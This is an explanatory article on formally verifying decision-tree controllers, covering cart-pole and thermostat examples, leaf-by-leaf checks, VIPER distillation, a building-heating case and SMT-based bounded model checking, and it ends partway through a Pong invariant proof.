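# Verifying decision-tree controllers: what can be proved about them, and how

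## What is a decision-tree controller, and what does it mean to verify one?

A controller is a rule that turns the state of a system into an action. A simple thermostat, for example, measures the temperature and switches the heating on or off. Engineers call the system under control the plant, and describe it with equations for how its state changes under each action. The controller and plant form a closed loop, since the action changes the state and the new state determines the next action. A digital controller samples the state at a fixed interval, called the control period, then picks an action and holds it constant until the next sample. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, a controller is usually called a "policy".

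A decision tree is one way to write down a controller's rule for choosing actions. It asks a sequence of yes/no questions about its input and gives the answer stored at the leaf where the sequence ends. In most work on verification, each question has the form "is x_i ≤ c?", which tests a single variable and is called an axis-aligned split. The states that reach a given leaf are those that satisfy a set of one-variable inequalities, so they form a box, with one interval (possibly unbounded) for each variable. The leaf boxes do not overlap, and together they cover the whole state space. A tree with n leaves has n − 1 questions and is equivalent, as a function, to a list of n boxes, each with an action.

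*Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) represents the closed loop as a triple (f, T, τ). The function f gives the plant's differential equation ẋ = f(x, u), where x is the state and u is the action; T is the tree; and τ is the control period. At each time kτ, the tree receives the state x(kτ) and returns an action u_k. The plant then follows ẋ = f(x, u_k) until time (k + 1)τ, when the tree receives the next state.

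### A tree with five nodes

One of their test systems will serve as the running example. In the cart-pole problem a pole stands on a cart that moves along a frictionless track, and the controller pushes the cart left (u = −1) or right (u = +1) to keep the pole upright. The state has four variables: the cart's position p and velocity v, the pole's angle θ and its angular velocity ω. Negative values of θ and ω mean that the pole leans, or swings, to the left. In the model of Schilling and colleagues the plant obeys

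ṗ = v,  v̇ = ψ − (1/22) φ cos θ,  θ̇ = ω,  ω̇ = φ,

where ψ = (10u + 0.05 ω² sin θ) / 1.1 and φ = (9.8 sin θ − ψ cos θ) / (2/3 + (5/11) cos² θ). The action enters only through the term 10u, a push of fixed strength to one side or the other.

The tree has two questions and three leaves. If θ ≤ −0.014, push left. Otherwise, if ω ≤ −0.201, push left. Otherwise push right. The control period is 0.02 seconds, which makes fifty decisions a second. Its leaf boxes are:

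| Leaf | Angle θ | Angular velocity ω | p and v | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | θ ≤ −0.014 | any | any | −1 (left) |
| 2 | θ > −0.014 | ω ≤ −0.201 | any | −1 (left) |
| 3 | θ > −0.014 | ω > −0.201 | any | +1 (right) |

Even a tree this small has features that matter for verification. Leaves 1 and 2 share an action, so crossing the border between them doesn't change the push, but even a tiny change in state that crosses into leaf 3 reverses the push at full force. The tree has no "do nothing" action and pushes right even when the pole is upright and motionless (θ = 0, ω = 0), so the pole can wobble near the vertical but never come to rest there. No question in the tree uses p or v, so nothing in it brings the cart back to the middle of the track.

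Schilling and colleagues required the angle θ to stay between −0.06 and 0.06. They allowed every start state in which all four variables lie between −0.05 and 0.05, and added a second set with the cart at rest in the centre, a smaller angle and an angular velocity of up to 0.2 in either direction. The main text of their paper gives the bound in degrees, but the unit must be radians, because some of the start angles would already break a bound of 0.06 degrees. The bound is therefore about 3.4 degrees. The requirement covers only the angle, so a controller proved to meet it could still let the cart drift off the end of a real track.

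### What one can ask of a controller

Verifying a controller means proving that it has a stated property, and the effort required depends heavily on the property. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates step-wise properties, which concern a single decision, from multi-step properties, which concern whole runs of the closed loop. The survey deals with neural networks, but the division fits trees equally well. Multi-step properties can usefully be split further into those with a time limit and those without.

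Step-wise properties can be checked using only the tree. An input-output rule specifies a set of inputs and the actions that the controller must not choose for them. In the survey's example, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead, and the controller must not choose "forward" for any sensor reading within the noise around that situation. For the cart-pole tree, one might require a push to the right whenever θ ≥ 0.02. The tree violates this rule. One counterexample, meaning a concrete state or run that violates the property, is θ = 0.03 with ω = −0.25, which falls in leaf 2. The rule is probably wrong here, because a pole that leans right but is already swinging back to the left may well need a push to the left.

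Pointwise robustness belongs to the same group. It is the largest distance within which every change to the input leaves the chosen action the same. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) measures this distance by the variable that changes most. At θ = 0.01 and ω = 0 the cart-pole tree pushes right, and the nearest state with a different action is 0.024 away, across the split on θ. Bastani and colleagues studied robustness mainly because one can check it without knowing the plant's equations. But it covers only one decision at a time. Marzari and colleagues point out that a controller can be robust at every step and still reach an unsafe state after many steps, because small errors compound.

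Verifying what happens to the pole requires taking the plant into account as well as the tree. With a time limit, the general form is the reach-avoid property: from every allowed start state, the system reaches a goal set within a given number of control periods and never enters an error set before that. Pure safety, such as the requirement on the pole's angle, is the special case without a goal. A task such as driving an underpowered car out of a valley within 200 steps has a goal but may have no error set. It also matters whether the property must hold at every moment or only at the sampling instants. Schilling and colleagues give the example of a quadrotor that is inside its safety corridor at every sample but briefly leaves it in between.

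Properties without a time limit are more demanding. An invariant is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. If an invariant contains the start states and no error state, the system is always safe. Stability requires a region around the target state from which every run converges to the target. The cart-pole tree cannot be stable in this sense because it never stops pushing, though it may still keep the pole within a narrow band forever. Bastani and colleagues also had a cart-pole tree with a perfect score, but the score only required that the pole not fall, and neither the tree nor the network behind it was stable. To prove stability, they had to train another tree with a linear function of the state at each leaf instead of a constant push. If the plant is subject to chance, such as gusts of wind, the natural long-run question is the probability that the system ever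 reaches an error state.

The verification method depends on the property. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, associate reach-avoid properties with computing reachable sets. A reachable set contains every state the closed loop can be in at a given time. For invariance and stability, they describe certificate functions, which assign a number to each state. If that number meets certain conditions along every run, the property holds.

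### Proof, testing and false alarms

People usually check a controller by running it many times, but this can be very misleading. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) tried to verify six tree controllers for CartPole, a standard benchmark version of the problem. Each had averaged at least 490 out of 500 over 30 runs. The score counts the steps until the pole falls or the cart leaves the allowed area, so it measures exactly the safety property in question. None of the six passed verification for 200 steps, and one could be verified for only 27. In one of the trees, 12 out of 100 million sampled start states led to a failure before step 200. At that rate, a test of 1,000 random starts has about a one in 8,000 chance of finding a failure, and it would take some 25 million starts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

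A directed search does better than random sampling. In this approach, which Manganaris and colleagues call falsification, a program looks for a start state from which the run violates the property, often by optimisation. Any violation it finds is conclusive. If it finds none, we can't tell whether the controller is safe or the search was too weak. A proof, by contrast, covers every start state in the allowed set.

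A verification method is sound if its verdict "safe" is always right, and complete if it recognises every safe system as safe. A method must be sound, but many give up completeness because they cannot compute the reachable set exactly. They instead use an over-approximation, a larger set that is guaranteed to contain the true one. If the larger set contains no error states, neither does the true one. If it does contain an error state, the system may never reach that state, in which case the counterexample is false.

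The cart-pole tree shows how such false alarms arise. Suppose that the true set of states after some step lies wholly in leaf 3, close to the border at θ = −0.014, and that the computed set is slightly too large and extends across the border. The method must then also follow the extra piece, where the tree pushes the cart to the left, although no real run does this. The extra piece moves away from the rest, grows, and may cross more borders. On CartPole, König and colleagues found that the computed box exceeded the smallest box around the true states by a median of at most 0.02% of its width in a single step, but this excess accumulates through such splitting. They therefore treat a "safe" verdict as a proof and an "unsafe" verdict as possibly inaccurate. They confirmed that two of the six trees are unsafe by finding actual failing runs, but the other four cases remain open.

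How often the alarms are false depends on the system. On a benchmark in which a car must climb out of a valley, König and colleagues divided the start positions into 16,384 small intervals and tried to prove for each that the car reaches the goal. Of the intervals without a proof, 98.6% contained a start position from which the car does not reach the goal, so over-approximation explains few of these failed proofs.

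Any proof about the closed loop covers only the stated time span and applies to the equations of the plant, not the physical machine. The first cart-pole safety proof for a tree, by Bastani and colleagues, used a linear approximation of the motion and covered ten steps, which is a fifth of a second at the control period of the running example. All six of König's trees also passed a ten-step check, including the two known to fail later, so a correct ten-step proof can give an engineer almost no information about whether the pole will stay up.

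### Where the trees come from

If another program has already computed a table of safe actions for a system, a tool such as *dtControl* (2020) can compress the table into a tree that is also guaranteed to be safe. For most nonlinear systems no such table exists, and the tree is produced by machine learning, which doesn't guarantee safety.

One can train a tree directly on the control task. This is difficult because a tree has hard thresholds, whereas the standard training methods adjust parameters in small, smooth steps. Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025) write in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* that direct methods, which soften the tree during training, are unstable and lose performance. Early experiments by Bastani and colleagues support this. A method that refitted a tree at every training step scored only 104 out of 200 on CartPole after 200,000 practice runs. The criticism may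 be out of date for easy tasks, since three of König's six high-scoring CartPole trees came from SYMPOL, a recent method that trains the tree directly.

The more common route is distillation, which means training a neural network and then training a tree to imitate it. The running example was made this way, and Chen and colleagues list uses in traffic signal control, autonomous vehicles and robotics. A proof about the distilled tree is enough if the tree is what runs on the machine, but it does not cover the network if the network stays in control. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, verify trees distilled from networks and then use random simulation to check whether the networks behave the same way. They report deviations below 0.6 percentage points, which is reassuring, but the evidence about the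 networks still comes from sampling and has the limits of sampling.

### How VIPER distils a network

Most distilled trees in this literature come from VIPER, the algorithm that Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2018. It needs a trained network and the network's Q-function. Q(s, a) is the total future reward from taking action a in state s and following the network from then on. V(s) is the same quantity when the network chooses the first action too. VIPER repeats four steps:

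1. Run the current controller in the plant and record the states it visits. In the first round the network itself drives. In every later round the latest tree does.
2. Label each recorded state with the action that the network would take there, and add the pair to a growing data set.
3. Draw a new training set from this data, choosing each state with a probability proportional to V(s) − min Q(s, a), the reward lost by taking the worst possible action there.
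4. Fit a new tree to the drawn sample with CART, a standard algorithm that builds a tree from the top by choosing one split at a time.

After the last round VIPER tests all the trees it has produced and returns the best.

The first two steps come from DAgger, an older imitation algorithm by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell. They address a weakness of plain copying. A tree trained only on the network's own runs gets no examples of the states its own small mistakes lead to, so it doesn't learn what to do there. For example, a good cart-pole network hardly ever lets the pole lean far, so its runs contain few examples of recovery. A later comparison, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), found that copying from the network's runs did worse than DAgger on the environments it tested.

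VIPER introduced the third step, the weighting. In many states the choice of action hardly matters. A push either way is easy to correct when the pole is nearly upright and still, but when it is about to fall, the wrong push loses all the remaining reward. A small tree has few splits, and the weighting directs them towards states where the choice matters. The weight is based on the worst action because the new tree does not exist yet, so its mistakes are unknown. When there are only two actions, as in cart-pole, the worst action is the only possible mistake.

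Bastani and colleagues justify this theoretically. They define the loss in a state s as V(s) − Q(s, a), where a is the action the tree chooses. The expected sum of this loss over the states the tree visits in a run equals how much less reward the tree earns than the network. Counting disagreements does not have this property. In a small example they construct, one controller agrees with the expert in every state it visits except one and earns nothing, while another disagrees in every state except one and earns almost the full reward. An algorithm that counts disagreements would choose the first controller.

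"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" also proves a bound on the loss of reward, but the proof requires a loss function that is convex in the controller's parameters, which is not the case for trees. VIPER is therefore a heuristic based on an algorithm with a guarantee, and the guarantee does not carry over to it. Even if the bound applied, it would cover only average reward, and the CartPole trees showed that a controller with a high average can still fail in rare cases.

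This method produces considerably smaller trees than plain DAgger, which treats all disagreements alike. Bastani and colleagues compared the two on the Atari game Pong, using the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as input instead of the screen image. For each method, they looked for the smallest tree that reached a given score.

| Score (maximum 21) | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
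|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

At a perfect score, the VIPER tree has 385 leaf boxes and the DAgger tree has 3,984. The size ratio ranges from about 4 at the lowest score to 27 at a score of 20, and all the data come from one game, so "ten times smaller" is only a rough guide. Because of the size difference, computing the robustness at one state took under 3 seconds for the smaller tree and 36 to 40 seconds for the larger one.

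VIPER alone does not produce the smallest tree that can do the task. Distilled trees tend to grow as large as the user allows. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) set a limit of 1,024 leaves and found that the CartPole tree grew far larger than the task needs. Schilling and colleagues also had to cut back their trees. They got the five-node tree by running VIPER on a cart-pole network and then removing the redundant nodes by hand.

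## What can be checked on the tree alone, without a model of the plant?

The usual way to check a step-wise property, which concerns a single decision, is leaf enumeration. Suppose a rule requires the controller to choose one of certain allowed actions for every input in a region R. The procedure visits each leaf in turn:

1. Work out the leaf's box.
2. Intersect the box with R. If nothing is left, the rule does not concern this leaf.
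3. If something is left, compare the leaf's action with the allowed ones. If it is not among them, every point of the intersection is a counterexample.

*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes how to compute all the boxes in one pass. The root's box is the whole input space. At a question "is x_t ≤ η?", the "yes" branch gets the parent's box with the upper end of variable t lowered to η, and the "no" branch gets it with the lower end raised to η. An end that is already tighter stays as it is. If R is also a box, its intersection with a leaf box has the larger of the two lower ends and the smaller of the two upper ends for each variable. The total work grows with the number of leaves times the number of variables. A tree with 1,000 leaves and ten variables needs about 10,000 interval comparisons, which take a computer a fraction of a second.

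Leaf enumeration is sound and complete, as the previous section defines those terms. The boxes cover the whole input space, so the check misses no input, and every point in a leaf's box leads to that leaf, so the check produces no false counterexamples.

Here is the procedure for two rules on the cart-pole tree: "if ω ≤ −0.3, push left" and "if θ ≤ 0, push left".

| Leaf | Action | Part of the leaf with ω ≤ −0.3 | Part of the leaf with θ ≤ 0 |
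|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | θ ≤ −0.014, ω ≤ −0.3 | θ ≤ −0.014 |
| 2 | left | θ > −0.014, ω ≤ −0.3 | −0.014 < θ ≤ 0, ω ≤ −0.201 |
| 3 | right | empty | −0.014 < θ ≤ 0, ω > −0.201 |

The first rule holds, because the only leaf that pushes right contains no state with ω ≤ −0.3. The second fails in leaf 3. For example, at θ = −0.01 and ω = 0, the pole leans slightly left and the tree pushes right. Schilling and colleagues describe their tree as pushing left when the pole leans left or swings left. That is a fair summary but not quite true, and a leaf check quickly finds the exceptions. They are harmless here, because Schilling and colleagues also proved that this tree keeps the pole's angle within its bound.

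Some rules tie several variables together, so that R is no longer a box. One example is "if θ + ω ≤ −0.3, push left". In leaf 3 the sum is always greater than −0.014 − 0.201 = −0.215, so the rule holds there. For a single linear inequality like this one, adding the extreme ends of the intervals is enough. With several inequalities, the extremes that satisfy one may violate another, so each leaf needs a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all constraints are linear. Solving it either finds a point in the leaf that satisfies every inequality or shows that there is none. Trees that test weighted sums of variables also need linear programs, because their leaf regions have slanted sides. Linear programs are easy to solve, so the check still takes little computation.

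### Distance to the nearest different action

Pointwise robustness follows from the same boxes. To change the action at a state x, one must move x into a leaf that has a different action. Suppose that leaf's box allows variable t to range over l_t < x_t ≤ r_t. The change needed in variable t is

- 0 if x_t is already inside the interval,
- x_t − r_t if it lies above,
- l_t − x_t if it lies below.

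Call this δ_t. If we measure distance by the variable that changes most, the distance to the box is the largest δ_t, and the robustness at x is the smallest such distance over all leaves with a different action:

ε(x) = min over leaves i with a_i ≠ a(x) of (max over variables t of δ_t(x, B_i)),

where B_i is the box of leaf i, a_i is its action and a(x) is the action that the tree takes at x.

At θ = ω = 0 the cart-pole tree pushes right. Moving to leaf 1 requires θ to fall by 0.014, and moving to leaf 2 requires ω to fall by 0.201. The robustness is the smaller of these two changes, 0.014.

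A state further out shows why the formula skips leaves with the same action. At θ = −0.05 and ω = −0.25 the tree pushes left. Leaf 2 is only 0.036 away, but it also pushes left. Reaching leaf 3 requires raising θ by 0.036 and ω by 0.049, so the robustness is 0.049, the larger of the two. With straight-line distance it would be about 0.061. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) covers a family of distance measures that includes both, and shows that computing the distance from a point to a box takes one step per variable for each of them. The number of steps for a single tree is therefore again the number of leaves times the number of variables.

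Chen, Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of steps further, to a multiple of the number of nodes, by computing the distance while walking down the tree. This works because each question tightens only one interval, so the distance in that variable can grow but never shrink, and a single comparison updates the maximum. To find the robustness at many states, one can instead store the boxes once and reuse them, as *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) does. These methods don't carry over directly to ensembles, for which the same problem is much harder.

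Bastani and colleagues instead formulate the distance to a leaf as a linear program. Its unknowns are a point s and a number ε. The point must satisfy every condition on the path to the leaf, and each of its variables must be within ε of its value in the original state. The VIPER paper prints the objective as "max ε", but the intended objective must be "min ε", because a larger ε only loosens the constraints and the maximum would be infinite for every leaf that any input can reach. For axis-aligned splits, the formula above gives the same answer without a solver.

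Robustness values depend on the units of the state variables, and the cart-pole state mixes radians with radians per second. If we wrote the angle in degrees and left the angular velocity in radians per second, leaf 1 would be 0.8 away from the upright state and leaf 2 would still be 0.201 away, so the nearest change of action would be a different one. A more meaningful check runs leaf enumeration on a box around the state that is as wide in each variable as the known error of that variable's sensor.

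No tree with more than one action can be robust everywhere, because robustness is close to zero at states right next to a border between two actions. Bastani and colleagues computed the robustness of their Atari Pong tree at five random states and found values between 0.5 and 2.8, but these don't give a lower limit for the rest of the game. A low value is not necessarily a fault. A good cart-pole controller has to switch direction near the upright state, so that state is close to a border.

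### Monotonicity, dead leaves and equivalence

Some properties compare the tree's outputs at different inputs. For example, a controller is monotone in a variable if raising that variable, with the others fixed, never lowers the output. The definition applies only when the actions have an order, as forces and temperatures do. Monotonicity in the pole's angle is a natural requirement for the cart-pole. If the tree pushes right at some angle, it should not switch to pushing left when the pole leans further right and nothing else changes.

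*mBART* (2016), a paper on statistical models built from monotone trees, gives the condition for a single tree to be monotone. No leaf may have a higher value than a neighbour above it, where neighbours are leaves whose boxes touch along some variable. To test one variable, a program goes through all pairs of leaves and compares the values of those where the upper end of one box is the lower end of the other and the boxes overlap in every other variable. Checking neighbours is enough because a point moving up along one variable passes through a chain of touching boxes, so if no single crossing lowers the value, the whole move doesn't either. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of leaves, which is manageable for trees with a few thousand leaves.

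In the cart-pole tree, leaves 2 and 3 lie above leaf 1 in θ, and leaf 3 lies above leaf 2 in ω. If left is −1 and right is +1, the output does not decrease from the lower leaf to the higher one in any of these three pairs. Comparing these pairs of leaves is enough to prove that the tree is monotone in both variables for all of the infinitely many pairs of states.

A dead leaf is one that no input can reach. Computing its box gives an empty interval, for example when a path requires both θ ≤ 0.1 and θ > 0.2. CART doesn't create dead leaves, since every leaf it makes contains some training data, but they can appear when someone edits a tree or joins two trees. A wider test also marks any leaf whose box lies entirely outside the range of values the sensors can deliver.

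Schilling and colleagues note that some leaves may never be used during a run, but finding out which ones requires a model of the plant. In the cart-pole problem, no allowed start state lies in leaf 2, because the angular velocity starts at −0.2 or higher and the leaf requires −0.201 or lower. Deleting the leaf for this reason would be wrong, because the angular velocity may reach that range later.

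We can check whether two trees are equivalent by intersecting each leaf of one with each leaf of the other. If two leaves overlap and their actions differ, the trees disagree on every input in the overlap. If there is no such pair, the trees compute the same function. For example, suppose a second cart-pole tree tests ω first: if ω ≤ −0.201, it pushes left; otherwise, if θ ≤ −0.014, it pushes left; otherwise it pushes right. Of the nine pairs of leaves, four overlap, and the actions agree in all four, so the order of the tests makes no difference here.

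This check is useful after someone has pruned a tree, simplified it by hand or rewritten it in another programming language. But computers round numbers, which limits the check in practice. König and colleagues verified the same controllers before and after a pruning step that leaves every action unchanged, and still got slightly different numbers of safe steps. They attribute this to rounding errors near the splits, which depend on how the tree is laid out.

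This check can compare two trees because both have box-shaped leaves. A neural network has no such leaves, so the check cannot show that a distilled tree agrees with its network. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) avoids the problem by converting the network into a tree that is equivalent by construction.

### Heating and cooling a building

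*Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024) applies leaf enumeration to a tree that controls heating and cooling in a simulated building. The building has five zones and an area of 463 square metres, and it was simulated under January weather in Pittsburgh and in Tucson. The tree takes six inputs: the zone's temperature, the outdoor temperature, humidity, wind speed, solar radiation and the number of people present. Every 15 minutes it returns a setpoint, the target temperature for heating or cooling. The winter comfort range is 20 to 23.5 °C.

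An and colleagues started with a controller that tries out many random sequences of setpoints in a learned model of the building and picks the best. Its choices varied a lot from run to run. At one moment, with the same weather each time, it chose the lowest setpoint (15 °C) and the highest (22 °C) with a probability of more than 10% each. Such a controller has no single action per region to check, so they ran it repeatedly on each sampled state, kept the most frequent choice and fitted a tree to the results with CART.

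They set three criteria for the tree:

- If the zone is too warm, the setpoint must be below the current zone temperature.
- If the zone is too cold, the setpoint must be above it.
- If the zone is comfortable, the probability that it stays comfortable must exceed a threshold chosen by the building manager.

The criteria for warm and cold zones fix only the direction of the correction, because its size depends on the weather. If a zone is half a degree too warm but cooling fast, 15 minutes at the lowest setpoint could make it too cold. Both criteria compare the action with the state rather than with a fixed list of actions, but they are still easy to check at a leaf. For a cold zone, the leaf's setpoint must be above every too-cold temperature in its box.

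For each leaf, the algorithm starts with the whole input space and narrows it with each condition on the path from the root. The paper's text describes the result as the "union" of the conditions' boxes, but the algorithm correctly takes their intersection, because an input reaches a leaf only if it satisfies every condition on the path.

The next line has a more serious problem. As printed, it selects a leaf for checking only if the leaf's whole region lies outside the comfort range. A leaf that covers zone temperatures from 19 to 21 °C would not be checked, although a zone at 19.5 °C is too cold. The line should select every leaf whose region overlaps the too-warm or too-cold range. CART puts its thresholds where they best separate the training data, so the tree may have no split at exactly 20 °C. If the program follows the printed line, the "100% guarantee" that An and colleagues claim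 for these two criteria does not cover leaves whose regions cross a comfort limit.

| | Pittsburgh | Tucson |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 1,199 | 3,291 |
| Leaves | 599 | 1,646 |
| Leaves corrected, zone too warm | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves corrected, zone too cold | 0 | 88 |
| Estimated probability of staying comfortable | 94.6% | 95.1% |

(A tree with 1,199 nodes must have 600 leaves, so one of the Pittsburgh figures is off by one.)

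The check found 88 faulty leaves in the Tucson tree, about 5% of the total. In each, the zone could be too cold while the setpoint was no higher than the zone's temperature. An and colleagues corrected these leaves by replacing the setpoint with the middle of the comfort range, which in winter is 21.75 °C. This value is above every too-cold temperature and below every too-warm one, so it satisfies both criteria at any leaf. They acknowledge that this correction ignores the risk of overshooting. In the simulated building, the trees saved 149.6 kWh a month in Pittsburgh and 71.8 kWh in Tucson compared with the default controller. We can't tell from the number of faulty leaves how much the faults would have mattered in practice, since the building might rarely or never have entered those regions.

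The criterion for comfortable zones can't be checked on the tree alone, because it depends on how the building responds. An and colleagues estimated how often it was met by Monte Carlo sampling, drawing many random cases and counting the successes. For each case, they took a state from past weather and building data, added a little noise, let the tree choose a setpoint and used the learned model to predict the temperature one step later. The estimates of 94.6% and 95.1% are the shares of cases in which the zone stayed comfortable.

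This estimate is much weaker than a proof. The paper gives neither the number of samples nor a margin of error. For the Pittsburgh figure, the margin would be about ±1.4 percentage points with 1,000 samples and about ±4.4 with 100. The estimate also applies only to weather like that in the data, and it depends on the accuracy of the learned model of the building.

The estimate also covers only one step. An and colleagues argue that checking one step ahead is equivalent to checking any number of steps, because if a run ever leaves the comfort range, the state just before it leaves would fail the one-step check. This argument holds if no state fails, but it doesn't extend to probabilities. If each step had an independent 5.4% chance of failure, a zone would stay comfortable for 20 steps, or five hours, only about a third of the time. Real failures probably come in clusters, so the true figure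 may be much better, but it can't be calculated from the one-step estimate.

Later work on energy in buildings seems to use trees mainly because they are readable. *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (2026) draws a learned battery controller as a tree whose leaves are "idle", "charge" and "discharge", and *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) trains trees for heat pumps. A review, *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026), found only two notable studies that use machine learning to produce tree-based energy managers, and in both the tree imitates another controller. Leaf enumeration would suit such trees well. Checking a rule such as "never discharge below 10% charge" on the battery tree would take one pass over the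 leaves.

### Good decisions, bad outcomes

A tree can obey every rule about its individual decisions while the system it controls still fails. For example, a tree can choose a setpoint above a cold zone's temperature, but the zone can still stay cold all day because the heater is too weak. The checks in this section also don't depend on the control period. If the cart-pole tree made a decision every 0.2 seconds instead of every 0.02, it would still satisfy the rule about ω, be monotone, and have a robustness of 0.014 at the upright state. But from that state, which is an allowed start, the tree pushes right, and by the plant's equations the pole passes the bound of 0.06 radians to the left after about 0.12 seconds, before the tree's next decision. With a period of 0.02 seconds, the same tree keeps the pole within the bound, so no check of the tree alone can establish that the closed loop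 is safe.

It is also hard to know in advance which rules to write. Bastani and colleagues distilled a 31-node tree that appeared to play a simplified version of Pong perfectly. When they checked the tree together with the game's equations, they found that if the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. They traced the failure to a region where the tree chose a clearly poor move. Leaf enumeration could have found this mistake only if someone had already thought to write a rule for that region.

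## How is the closed loop written as a formula that a solver can decide?

One way to prove something about the closed loop is to describe all its runs of a given length in a single logical formula, then have a program search for a run that fails. The program, an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, takes a formula made of equations and inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not". It either finds numbers that make the formula true or proves that there are none. This technique is called bounded model checking, where "bounded" refers to the fixed number of steps.

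For a run of n steps, the formula contains n + 1 copies of the state variables, s_0 to s_n, one for each sampling instant. It has three parts, joined by "and":

- **Start:** s_0 is an allowed start state.
- **Steps:** for each t from 1 to n, s_t is the state the plant reaches from s_{t−1} under the tree's action.
- **Failure:** the run violates the property.

For a safety property, the failure part is "at least one of s_0, …, s_n is an error state". For a goal that the system must reach within n steps, it is "all of s_0, …, s_n are outside the goal". The formula contains the negated property because a solver searches for a single example, while a proof has to cover all runs. If the solver finds a solution, the values of s_0 to s_n are a complete failing run that an engineer can replay. If the solver reports that there is no solution, this proves that no run fails within n steps.

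### One implication per leaf

The step part has to combine the tree with the plant. Suppose that the plant is linear, so that the next state is s′ = As + Bu + c, where A and B are fixed matrices, c is a fixed vector and u is the action. If leaf i has the box B_i and the action a_i, the step part is

(s ∈ B_1 ⇒ s′ = As + Ba_1 + c) and … and (s ∈ B_L ⇒ s′ = As + Ba_L + c),

where L is the number of leaves. Every state lies in exactly one leaf box, so exactly one of the conditions holds and the formula fixes a single next state. If the plant itself has several linear pieces, as a bouncing ball does, the formula needs one implication for each combination of a leaf and a piece.

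A thermostat gives the smallest example. Its tree has one question, "is T ≤ 20?", and switches the heating on if the answer is yes. Suppose that the temperature T rises by 0.5 degrees per step with the heating on and falls by 0.5 with it off. The step part is then

(T ≤ 20 ⇒ T′ = T + 0.5) and (T > 20 ⇒ T′ = T − 0.5).

For the cart-pole tree we first have to simplify the plant. Near the upright position sin θ is close to θ and cos θ is close to 1. With these replacements, and one straight step of 0.02 seconds in place of the differential equation, the pole's motion becomes

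θ′ = θ + 0.02 ω,  ω′ = ω + 0.175 θ − 0.162 u.

The tree's first leaf becomes the implication "if θ ≤ −0.014, then θ′ = θ + 0.02 ω and ω′ = ω + 0.175 θ + 0.162", and the other two leaves become implications of the same form. We can leave out the cart's position and velocity because neither the tree nor these two equations use them. A ten-step check needs 22 variables (eleven copies of θ and ω) and 30 implications (three per step).

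Bastani and colleagues introduced this kind of encoding for tree controllers, but their paper prints the step part with "or" between the implications instead of "and". That version constrains nothing. An implication with a false condition counts as true, and every state lies outside at least one leaf box, so at least one implication is always true and makes the whole "or" true. In the thermostat, T = 20 and T′ = 100 would be an acceptable step, because the condition T > 20 is false. With this formula, a solver would report a counterexample for every controller, however good. Z3, the solver that Bastani and colleagues used, did return proofs, so their program must have used a different formula from the printed one. They probably meant an "or" between "and"s:

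(T ≤ 20 and T′ = T + 0.5) or (T > 20 and T′ = T − 0.5).

This is equivalent to the version with implications joined by "and", as long as the boxes don't overlap. If the second leaf's condition is mistakenly written as T ≥ 20, the two versions differ at T = 20. The implications require T′ to be both 20.5 and 19.5, which is impossible, so the formula rules out all runs through T = 20 and the solver could miss a failure there. The other version allows both next states, which can at worst produce a false counterexample.

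### From one step to all time

A bounded check normally proves nothing about step n + 1. It can do so if the start set is chosen well. Take the interval from 19.5 to 20.5 degrees both as the thermostat's start set and as the range it must not leave. The formula for a single step is

19.5 ≤ T_0 ≤ 20.5, and the step part, and (T_1 < 19.5 or T_1 > 20.5).

If T_0 ≤ 20, then T_1 is between 20 and 20.5. If T_0 > 20, then T_1 is above 19.5 and at most 20. In both cases T_1 stays in the interval, so the formula has no solution. T_1 is therefore also an allowed start, so the same argument applies to T_2 and every later temperature. This makes the interval an invariant, which is why checking one step proves safety for all time.

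The same proof extends to other starting temperatures. From 17 degrees, the temperature reaches 19.5 after five steps, and a five-step check shows that every run starting between 17 and 20.5 degrees enters the interval by then. By the invariant, the temperature then stays in the interval.

A one-step check can also fail for a safe system. If the thermostat starts at 19.75 degrees, the temperature alternates between 19.75 and 20.25 and never leaves the range from 19.7 to 20.3. But that range is not an invariant, because a temperature of 20 would rise to 20.5. The solver would report T = 20 as a counterexample, even though no run from 19.75 reaches it. The proof therefore depends on finding a suitable set, which the solver can check but doesn't supply.

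### Proving that a tree never loses at Pong

Bastani and colleagues used an invariant to prove that a property holds for all time in a simplified version of Pong. A wall replaces the opponent, and the ball bounces off the top, the sides and the paddle at the bottom without losing speed. The screen is 30 units wide and 20 high, and the paddle is 8 units long. The state has five numbers: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. At each step the tree moves the paddle left or right or leaves it where it is. The player loses if the ball reaches the bottom and misses the paddle.

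The property to prove is that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen returns to the upper half within 40 steps. Every return is a new allowed start, so the argument can be repeated indefinitely, provided that the model treats a missed ball as lost for good. The limit is 40 steps because the ball travels at most 40 vertical units down and back up, and it moves at least one unit vertically per step. Without a minimum vertical speed, a nearly horizontal ball could take arbitrarily long to return, so no fixed number of steps would be enough.

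Two observations shorten the check. It only has to cover starting states where the ball is moving down, because a ball moving up bounces off the top and comes down again. It then only has to show that the ball later moves up, because only the paddle can turn the ball around at the bottom.

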